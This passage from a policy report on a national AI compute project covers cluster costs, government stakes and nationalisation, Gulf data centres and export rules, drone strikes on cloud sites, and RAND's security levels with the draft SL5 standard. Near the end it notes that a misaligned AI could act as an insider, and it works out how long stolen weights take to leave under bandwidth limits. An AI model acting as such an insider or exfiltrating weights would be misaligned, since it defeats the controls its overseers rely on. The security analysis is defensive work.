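If the chips last four years, they cost $181 billion a year. The buildings and power plants cost another $41 billion a year. At Colossus 2's cost, $1 trillion buys about 26 gigawatts of computing equipment. Electricity to run and cool it would add perhaps $20 billion a year, bringing the total to $242 billion a year.

| Useful life of the chips | Yearly cost at 8% | Yearly cost at 12% |
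|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $294 billion | $323 billion |
| 4 years | $242 billion | $271 billion |
| 6 years | $191 billion | $219 billion |

The developer has other costs too, such as salaries. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure, 57% of its $33.2 billion in revenue, and still made a small operating loss. A company that spent the same share of its revenue on computing and infrastructure would need about $430 billion in revenue a year to pay for the cluster. That is over five times Anthropic's annualized revenue in October, and about one and a half times the $280 billion a year that OpenAI hopes to reach by about 2030.

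The life of the chips affects the yearly cost more than the interest rate does, which limits what a federal guarantee could do. If a guarantee cut the cost of capital from 8% to 4%, the yearly cost would fall from $242 billion to about $215 billion, a saving of 11%, assuming the chips last four years. In exchange, taxpayers would carry the risk of a trillion-dollar failure. A guarantee would help more in a crisis, when lenders might refuse to lend at any rate.

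### The 2025 dispute over a backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could provide a backstop for the company's chip financing. She meant a guarantee that would persuade lenders to offer better terms. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other companies would replace any that failed.

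Friar withdrew the word, and Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States. But in October OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to data centres and servers. If every part of a $1 trillion cluster qualified, the credit would cost taxpayers $350 billion even if the cluster succeeded, whereas a guarantee costs them nothing unless the borrower defaults.

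Sacks's argument holds if one company fails. But a general fall in demand would hurt all the companies at once, along with Oracle, Nvidia and their lenders, leaving nobody to take over the contracts. With capex at over 2% of GDP, a president might then find it hard to keep the promise. Lenders who expect a rescue may already be charging too little interest for the risk.

### Shares for the government

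By 2026 the discussion had turned from guarantees to ownership. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had talked with Altman for over a year about OpenAI giving shares to the government. A public fund would hold the shares, and its returns could go to American households. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger public stake of 50% in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that he and Sanders weren't "that far apart" on economics.

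The government already has experience as a shareholder. In Trump's second term it has announced 43 deals for shares, or for rights to buy them, worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest was the $8.9 billion stake in Intel, which carries no board seat. Analysts say that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority. When *TIME* asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake.

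If OpenAI gave its shares away, the deal would add nothing to the country's compute, because the company would receive no money. The deal would also give the government a conflict of interest, a concern Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Officials deciding whether a model was safe to release would know that a delay would lower the value of the public's shares.

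### Calls to nationalise, and the case against

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *The Guardian* that the United States should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove commercially unviable, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). They think failure is plausible because each model costs a great deal and may earn well for only a few months, while Chinese developers give away models that are not far behind. They believe the laboratories would still be valuable to the public.

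This plan would give the government researchers and models at a low price, but perhaps not much compute. Oracle will own the chips OpenAI uses at the New Mexico site. A bankrupt company can usually abandon its leases, so the government could escape most of the commitments. It would then have to rent the chips again or buy them.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensating their owners. The law makes this very hard. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. The Act's rated orders don't transfer ownership. If the government paid compensation, Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, equal to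 six years of spending at the Apollo program's peak share of GDP.

Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, suspects that the laboratories want to be nationalised. He reasons, in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, that they face unlimited liability for the damage their systems could do and that only the government could absorb it. He offers no evidence about their intentions. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) points out that Amodei and Altman have asked for more government involvement but have not mentioned nationalisation.

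Adam Thierer argues against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft". In his view, people find out which ideas work when many companies can try them in a market, whereas a government owner would have to choose the firms and technical approaches in advance. He would deal with the risks and the distribution of wealth through broad taxes and general regulation.

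The argument about discovery is strong against a single merged laboratory, because nobody yet knows whether more chips are best used for one large training run or thousands of experiments, and companies are trying both. The argument is weaker against a small non-voting stake, which gives officials no formal say over research. Thierer could answer that a government which also grants permits and export licences doesn't need votes to apply pressure. His remedies don't address the military case for a project, since neither a tax nor a general regulation would give the government its own model.

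The Pentagon doesn't seem to want the government to own AI companies, even in part. Asked in September 2026 whether the government should take stakes in them, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said "I hope not", according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also opposed nationalisation.

### What public money would buy

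Private investors have already passed the historical benchmarks, so the case for public money must rest on something other than scale. The White House wants companies to pay most of the cost of the Genesis Mission too, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа*.

Secrecy is one possible reason to choose public money. Anthropic had to publish its revenue, computing costs and commitments to sell its shares, and rivals can read them too. Congress can pay for a classified programme without disclosing such details. But a gigawatt data centre is visible to satellites, so secrecy would hide how the project used its chips better than how many it had.

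A DX rating would give the government priority over new chips at little cost, but most of those chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers. An advance purchase could increase supply, because a manufacturer with a guaranteed customer can more easily borrow to build a factory.

Control over how compute is used is harder to get from private investment, because owning shares isn't enough. Anthropic's founders, for example, control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through shares with no claim on profits, and a separate trust elects most of the company's board. Private clusters also have to bring in revenue, while a public one could spend 100 days on a single training run without serving any customers.

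The government may not need to build its own cluster to have that freedom. On the figures above, 100 days of the $1 trillion cluster cost about $66 billion in capital and electricity. The company would also lose up to $118 billion in revenue, and might demand that much or more if customers were likely to leave for good. Either sum is far below the price of a new cluster, so a government that needed only one very large run would do better to rent. Renting would lose this advantage if the government needed the cluster continuously for several years.

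Public money could also keep construction going when investors lose confidence. Shares on the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell by more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's debut, partly because of doubts about AI financing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A long slump could slow the American build-out while a rival with state funding carried on. Multiyear federal contracts like those the congressional commission proposed would reduce that risk. Yearly appropriations would reduce it less, because Congress could lose interest and stop renewing them.

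## The Gulf data centres and the case against siting clusters there

Gulf states have offered to host clusters as well as finance them. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Middle Eastern autocracies were promising AI companies boundless electricity, and he thought their rulers wanted a say over AGI in return. He also repeated a rumour of a 1-gigawatt cluster in Kuwait. A year later, the US government agreed to help build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

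### Theft, seizure and leverage

Aschenbrenner's objection in Situational Awareness combines three dangers, which depend on different conditions.

A host could steal the model weights and perhaps pass them to China. Aschenbrenner points out that physical access makes this easier, because someone close to the machines can use side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as a processor's timing or power use. For the theft to matter, the site must hold a model worth stealing, and the model's protections must fail against people who control the building. The host must also be willing to risk its relationship with Washington, or be unable to keep out another country's spies. The thief wouldn't need the cluster, because it could run a copy of the model elsewhere.

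A host could also seize the data centre when the race to AGI becomes intense, and build or run AGI itself. Any government has enough police to take a building, but running the cluster without its American operators is harder, and Nvidia would send no more chips or spare parts. A host that seized only chips would still have to train a model on them. Seizure is therefore most tempting when the data centre already holds a finished model that the host values more than the future chips and military protection it would lose.

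If the United States relied on the cluster, the host could win concessions with just an unspoken threat to seize it or cut its power. Aschenbrenner compares this to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s. Such a threat works only if the cluster holds a large share of US compute and would take a long time to replace.

### The 2025 agreements

The 5-gigawatt campus was announced during Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. Its first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. G42's data-centre business, Khazna, is constructing the buildings. Under the 2025 plan, OpenAI and Oracle would operate the cluster.

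Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the campus's owner is hardly independent of the state that might seize it. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's US data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

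Egan reports that the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, a year's imports would equal 1.25 million H100s, or about 4% of what buyers worldwide were on course to receive in 2026. A year's imports would be enough to fill Stargate UAE.

*Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives that cost for the whole five-gigawatt campus, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. Reuters' figure is much more plausible if the price includes chips. At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, computing equipment would cost about $38 billion for one gigawatt and $190 billion for five.

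The agreement with Saudi Arabia consisted of deals between companies. Egan values these deals at over $80 billion in AI investment across the two countries. The main Saudi party is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which launched it that same week. Nvidia said Humain would start with 18,000 of its GB300 chips and could install several hundred thousand over five years, in data centres totalling up to 500 megawatts. In November 2025, the Department of Commerce authorised Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's limit was 7% of the yearly number of chips in the May deal.

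Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In August, a Khazna executive said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that workers were installing equipment inside. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described this phase as almost finished in October, but The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported later that month that its progress was unclear. In mid-November, Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* still described Stargate UAE as under construction. The campus's other four gigawatts are only planned.

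### Licences and their conditions

Construction of the Stargate UAE data centre began before Washington had settled the rules for the chips. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) described those rules as undefined five months after the announcement.

In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members have the easiest access to exceptions from export licensing. It cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its promises to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Only named parties can receive certain advanced chips without a licence, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects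 some press reports that the change made AI chips licence-free for the whole country. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check that the recipient and every end user are on the approved list. Emirati subsidiaries of American companies can apply to join the list.

A second rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE unless every party to the transaction is preapproved. Exporters also need a licence to supply American chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know gives companies with their headquarters or a parent in China more than a set amount of remote computing. The limit also covers companies based or owned in certain other countries. It applies to the combined total across linked sites,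 so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between buildings.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. In 100 days at 40% of full speed, those chips could do about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, around a 200th of the computation used to train Grok 4. This makes it very hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi within the rules, though it could still run several copies of an existing one.

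The November rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, part of a Biden-era rule that the US government had already said it would not enforce. The new conditions cover who gets the chips and who uses them, but do much less to limit which models an American company may load onto them.

### The case for building there

The Gulf's main attraction is speed. The National reports that projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the American grid. In the UAE, state-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. But the country doesn't have enough spare electricity for the campus. It used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, including 3 in data centres. At full load, Stargate UAE alone would use 8.8 terawatt-hours a year and the full campus 44, a quarter of current national consumption.

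The UAE is therefore building more power plants. A gas plant at Al Dhafra, intended for data centres, will supply 1 gigawatt for $980 million. A $6.1 billion project will combine 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to provide 1 gigawatt day and night from 2027. The gas plant's price of $980 per kilowatt is almost exactly what Aschenbrenner assumed for American plants, and less than a third of the price of SB Energy's in Ohio. So the Gulf can build gas plants at about the price he thought America could achieve if it changed its rules. But even if the campus took all the power from both projects, it would have only two of the five gigawatts it needs.

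Gulf capital is another attraction. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that helped found Stargate, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and closed a new fund of nearly $50 billion in summer 2026, according to a promotional article in Gulf News. Emirati investment in American data centres means the chip deal could also increase compute in the United States. But investors can demand concessions before they pay for the next project, so building every cluster at home would not remove the Gulf's leverage.

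Supporters also want to keep the Gulf from turning to China. Egan argues that supplying partners with compute crowds out Chinese technology and gives Washington more influence over how they use AI. Amos Hochstein, a former US energy envoy, told a Semafor conference that he would rather work with the UAE than with Spain, which he said had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its intelligence systems. He thought the United States had never managed to restrict technology and should court countries that might otherwise move towards China.

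That argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2026. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it would struggle to send Abu Dhabi half a million advanced chips a year while its own companies were short of them. China could become a serious alternative supplier if its factories caught up. The Emirati promise to cut AI ties with China also has some value now, since secrets as well as equipment could pass through those ties.

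American control of the machines is supposed to limit the risks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in May 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres and offer cloud services from them. Heim's point that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment is a reason to prefer this arrangement to selling the chips. But his point assumes that the provider controls the building. In Abu Dhabi, the operators could disable accounts or erase weights remotely, but the host would still control the site, the electricity and the workers' visas.

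Egan supports the partnerships on condition that frontier training stays in the United States and its closest allies, and that safeguards keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. She also suggests giving partners good AI applications, so that they have less reason to want frontier clusters of their own.

### Running models instead of training them

Keeping training at home protects some secrets. A training cluster holds unfinished models, training code and experimental results, any of which could help a rival build the next model. A cluster that only serves users doesn't need them, and losing it would interrupt a service but wouldn't stop work on a new model.

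An inference cluster needs a copy of the model's weights, and a thief who copies them there gets the same file as one who copies them from the training cluster. Running models abroad is safer than training them there only if the company keeps its best models at home or sends them abroad after they have lost much of their value. Either would conflict with the plan for Stargate UAE, which Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says will connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

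The same chips can also do both jobs. If it matched Colossus 2's efficiency, Stargate UAE would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, enough for about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 100 days, or eight times the computation that went into Grok 4. Even the first 200 megawatts could exceed Grok 4's total. The planned cluster is already big enough for frontier training, so Egan's rule against such training in the Gulf would have to limit how the chips are used.

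### How much American compute is at stake

If sales keep growing at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the United States will have about 38 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The table compares the Abu Dhabi plans with that total, using Colossus 2's 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

| Stage | Power | H100-equivalents | Compared with the US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 0.24 million | 0.6% |
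| All of Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 1.2 million | 3% |
| Full campus | 5 GW | 5.9 million | 15% |

If the published power figures include cooling, the chip counts fall by a sixth to a third. More efficient chips would raise these counts, but they would also raise the American total, which will be much larger before anyone could finish the campus.

A loss of 3% would hardly affect a national project. The comparison with oil fails at this size, since the United States imported about a third of its oil in 1973. A single company could still be vulnerable. OpenAI has contracts for 10 gigawatts in the United States, so using all of Stargate UAE would add a tenth to its capacity. A threat to withdraw that much during a shortage might change the company's behaviour even if it didn't worry the US government.

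These percentages are a poor guide to the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one server with the right weights on it. A small site in the Gulf can therefore be as dangerous as a large one.

### Can Washington enforce the terms?

The US government has the most control over the chips before they leave the country. It can approve them in batches, as it did in November 2025, and withhold the next batch if something goes wrong. The November 2026 rule extends this control to chips already abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that already has the chips must get American permission before it starts providing restricted access, and suppliers must warn customers of this when they ship the chips.

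The rule relies on data centres to identify their users. Exporters must collect evidence of a data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese interests own or control any customer. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use. This gives honest operators a reason to keep records. It is less useful against an operator that falsifies them, because 750 H100s are only about 0.3% of the capacity due in the first phase, and an inspector could not detect their misuse by counting chips.

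Enforcement also depends on the host wanting more chips. Cancelling future shipments is normally a severe punishment because clusters soon become outdated. It would be much weaker in the situation Aschenbrenner feared, where AGI seemed within reach using the machines already there. A licence also deters seizure and overt threats better than theft, because Washington might never learn that someone had copied the weights.

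American military protection may deter the UAE more than the chip rules do. US troops are stationed at Al Dhafra Air Base, near the Stargate site, and the UAE would be risking that protection for one cluster. The base has also brought a risk of attack by another country, which Aschenbrenner's three arguments leave out.

### The 2026 strikes

Iran attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), confirmed the damage. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones directly struck two AWS sites in the UAE and that another landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Iran said it had targeted Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data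 centers in the UAE*. Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

AWS divides each region into at least three physically separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that if one fails the others can take over. This protects customers from a fire or a power cut, but a country with drones can hit several zones in one night. The March strikes put two of the UAE's three zones offline, and Bahrain lost a second zone in April. In September, AWS said it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones, and that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most Bahrain customers had moved their work elsewhere in time. Others lost data permanently, according to Markovic's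 *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

A large training cluster would be harder to replace than a cloud service. Its owner can keep copies of the weights in another country, so an attack would not necessarily destroy the model. But the chips have to work together, and there is no spare gigawatt of capacity nearby to continue the run. The guards, fences and cameras at a commercial data centre are meant to stop intruders and offer no protection against drones.

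Stargate UAE was not damaged, but Iran's armed forces named it as a possible target in an April video that mapped its location. In October, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could be attacked if the war resumed. Khazna says its own data centres kept running throughout the conflict, but this offers limited reassurance about Stargate, because its American partners make it more like Amazon's sites than an ordinary Emirati one.

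A commercial owner may be able to afford the risk. On the earlier assumptions of 8% interest and chips that last four years, a cluster costs about 24% of its purchase price each year. A 5% yearly chance of losing everything would add five percentage points, raising the cost of a $30 billion cluster from about $7.3 billion a year to $8.8 billion. Cheap, early power might justify the extra cost. For a national project in a close race, the problem would be the year lost installing replacement chips, even if insurance paid for them.

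Limiting clusters to close democratic allies, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would not remove the danger of attack by a hostile neighbour. South Korea would qualify, and it is within range of North Korea's missiles. Distance from such a neighbour and good air defences matter more here than the host's form of government.

Emirati officials have responded by reconsidering the campus. Sources told Reuters in September that the first phase would continue with added protection, while the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country. Planners were considering underground buildings, interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and its details were under continuous review.

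Dispersal would make the sites harder to destroy but would weaken the reason for choosing the Gulf. The National points out that every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling, and that splitting a cluster can slow large training runs. Thieves would also have more buildings from which to steal weights. A scattered network could still answer users' questions, because answering them doesn't require every chip to work on the same task. The Iranian strikes may therefore push the UAE towards the role Egan proposed for it, running models that others have trained.

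## Security levels for clusters: RAND's scale and the SL5 standard

Concrete and interceptors protect a cluster's buildings, but they do little against someone who copies the model weights. A rival that steals the weights gets what the compute lead produced without paying for the compute. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, a thief could generate roughly 12 trillion words for what it cost to train GPT-4.

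A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and China has only about a seventh of the American compute. The stolen model would also fall behind as American companies trained new ones. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worries most that China will steal a model that can do AI research by itself, because China could then use it to develop better models. This theft would end the American lead in models, but Aschenbrenner goes too far in thinking the whole lead would vanish. Automated researchers need chips both to think and to run experiments, so the United States would have to rely on its lead in chips.

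### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A laboratory also has to protect its algorithmic secrets, the methods that let it train a better model on the same chips. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that protecting these was more urgent than protecting the weights, because stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much, while laboratories were already working out the methods for AGI. He estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, two years of secrets are worth a tenfold increase in compute, and four years a hundredfold. Export controls, by comparison, perhaps tripled what Chinese laboratories paid for compute.

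If American laboratories have seven times China's compute, and methods two years ahead make that compute ten times as effective, their effective lead is seventyfold. Stealing the methods would cut it to sevenfold. This calculation assumes that China can't discover the methods itself, but DeepSeek's success suggests that Chinese researchers can find many of them.

RAND's study leaves out secrets such as a model's architecture, partly because they are much harder to guard than weights. The architecture, the pattern of calculations chosen before training, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many people need to know it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, points out that the weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) notes that an algorithmic secret can be a couple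 of lines of code. She gives the example of a Google engineer who left with over 500 documents about chip design.

Aschenbrenner still thinks the secrets can be protected. He estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a particular breakthrough, so the laboratory could vet and monitor them closely. He also points to trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. But those firms mainly face competitors, not a foreign intelligence service. In June 2024, he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but the public can't tell whether he was right, because successful espionage often stays hidden.

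### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff from frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skills, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which have already worked against real targets. The methods range from exploiting software flaws and using stolen passwords to bribery, break-ins and measuring the signals that machines give off.

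Experts then scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security, so an attacker who tries many times has a better chance. RAND combined the experts' opinions into rough averages. It generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method that the defence blocks, then adjusted the levels after discussing them further with the experts.

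| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, regular updates, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Encrypted weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
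| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, encryption of weights in use, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

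The layers help only if they fail independently. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each one, one attempt in 256 would get through eight layers, compared with one in four for two. An attacker who found a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine would bypass them all.

RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. SL5 is therefore an informed judgement about what might work, and nobody has tested it against the attackers it is meant to stop.

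### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the top level. Its authors published the first draft in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that Thiergart helps to lead. The task force's participants include AI laboratories, data-centre operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The aim is to let a laboratory reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

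The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of published research. It is written mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, and it covers research secrets and software as well as weights.

The Red Zone, the outermost part of the design, is a secure area that can be a whole data centre or an office in San Francisco. Its rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms for highly classified information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Entrances have two interlocking doors so that nobody can follow an authorised person inside. The draft bans wireless devices and allows windows only where safety codes require them. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and at least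 two of them must be present at all times.

All computers that can reach protected information sit inside Red Zones on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Encrypted links can join Red Zones in different places. Each link has two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Within this network, the weights stay in Weight Enclaves, each in a single building. Training, inference and any other work that needs direct access to the weights happen there. The laboratory must test and digitally sign every program before it runs in an enclave, so researchers can't write and run code there interactively. AI models can still design experiments and run them in confined environments on the wider network, where the rules are looser.

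The enclaves also need chips that protect data even if an attacker controls the host computer. The chips must encrypt what they send one another, run only signed code, and detect tampering. Current products don't fully meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends partly on the main processor, and chipmakers' commercial security models exclude physical attacks.

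The draft leaves some important choices to the laboratory, whose own security chief would certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this self-certification gives real assurance. They also accept that a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers didn't intend) could act as an insider, but they leave specific measures against this to later versions.

### How long the weights take to leave

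A limit on outgoing data turns the size of the weights into a defence. The draft requires hardware to enforce it, so an attacker who controls the enclave's software still can't raise it. Take a model whose weights fill 4 terabytes and a link limited to 1 megabit per second. There are eight bits in a byte, so copying the file takes:

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} = 3.2 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 370 \text{ days}$$

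A higher limit makes the model more useful but also speeds up theft. The table assumes that each running copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second and that each token takes up about 4.5 bytes.

| Limit | Time to copy 4 terabytes | Copies of the model whose full output fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 370 days | 560 |
| 10 megabits per second | 37 days | 5,600 |
| 100 megabits per second | 3.7 days | 56,000 |
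| 1 gigabit per second | 9 hours | 560,000 |

These times assume the thief uses the whole link. A thief who used only a tenth of it to avoid detection would need ten times as long, but one who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need a quarter of the time. The draft doesn't set a limit and says laboratories should choose one to suit the size of their models. If future models become much smaller, they will take less time to steal over the same link.

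A laboratory can reduce the traffic by sending out only conclusions and keeping the model's long intermediate reasoning in the enclave. This suits internal research better than a popular public service. If a billion users each received 1,000 words a day, the answers would total about 6 terabytes a day, more than the size of the model. A company could serve its users from many sites, but it would then have to guard the weights at each one.

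Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* says unusual traffic can alert the company to a theft in progress, and the company expects to lower the limits enough to make undetected theft very difficult. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would work well with little inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's experience supports the first group on feasibility, but the company hasn't shown that its limits would stop a state from stealing.

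The limit also conflicts with training runs that link many sites, as Epoch AI's $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP run would have to. The draft bars direct network links between enclaves, and anything too large for the outgoing limit must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day. A 100-day run would then have about 100 exchanges, and nobody knows whether that is enough to train a frontier model. Until someone finds out, a national project may have to choose between the largest possible run and the highest level of security.

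### Isolation and the pace of research

Aschenbrenner's demands are stricter than the draft's in some ways. He wants models to be both trained and run in air-gapped data centres guarded like the most secure military bases. All researchers would work in secure rooms, pass intensive vetting, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave their jobs. At least two people would have to approve any code before it ran.

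He doesn't think companies can do this alone. The government can investigate employees more deeply, threaten leakers with prison and use the National Security Agency's expertise. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably still steal AGI weights after an all-out private security effort, if that were its top priority. The expert thought getting the chance below 10% would take something like a government project. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence, but the draft partly supports it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against such an attacker, and note that only the government and its contractors can buy the strongest encryption devices.

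People who work on laboratory security object that full isolation is impractical for research. In a conference talk, *So you think you can airgap?*, Edher (2026) says that Anthropic protects its weights without a true air gap because its researchers work remotely. Its method relies on the weights being terabytes in size while legitimate traffic runs at megabytes per second. At 1 megabyte per second, transferring 4 terabytes out would take 46 days. An air gap isn't a complete defence either, since states have broken into isolated networks, including that of an atomic weapons programme.

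Thiergart wants SL5 but has similar doubts about government methods. In her view, US security clearances take too long, and many of the laboratories' technical staff aren't US citizens. She also thinks that dividing information as strictly as secret programmes do would slow research too much, and that few engineers would move to a desert to live beside a data centre. The draft tries to avoid these problems with secure offices in cities and its own clearance system, but it still requires an air gap.

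Aschenbrenner replies that the country should accept some delay. He argues that a company that slows down by 10% may lose customers to a rival, but the United States is better off keeping 90% of its pace than having everything stolen. IAPS gives a related reason for government action. Companies underinvest in security because part of the harm from a breach falls on their competitors and on national security.

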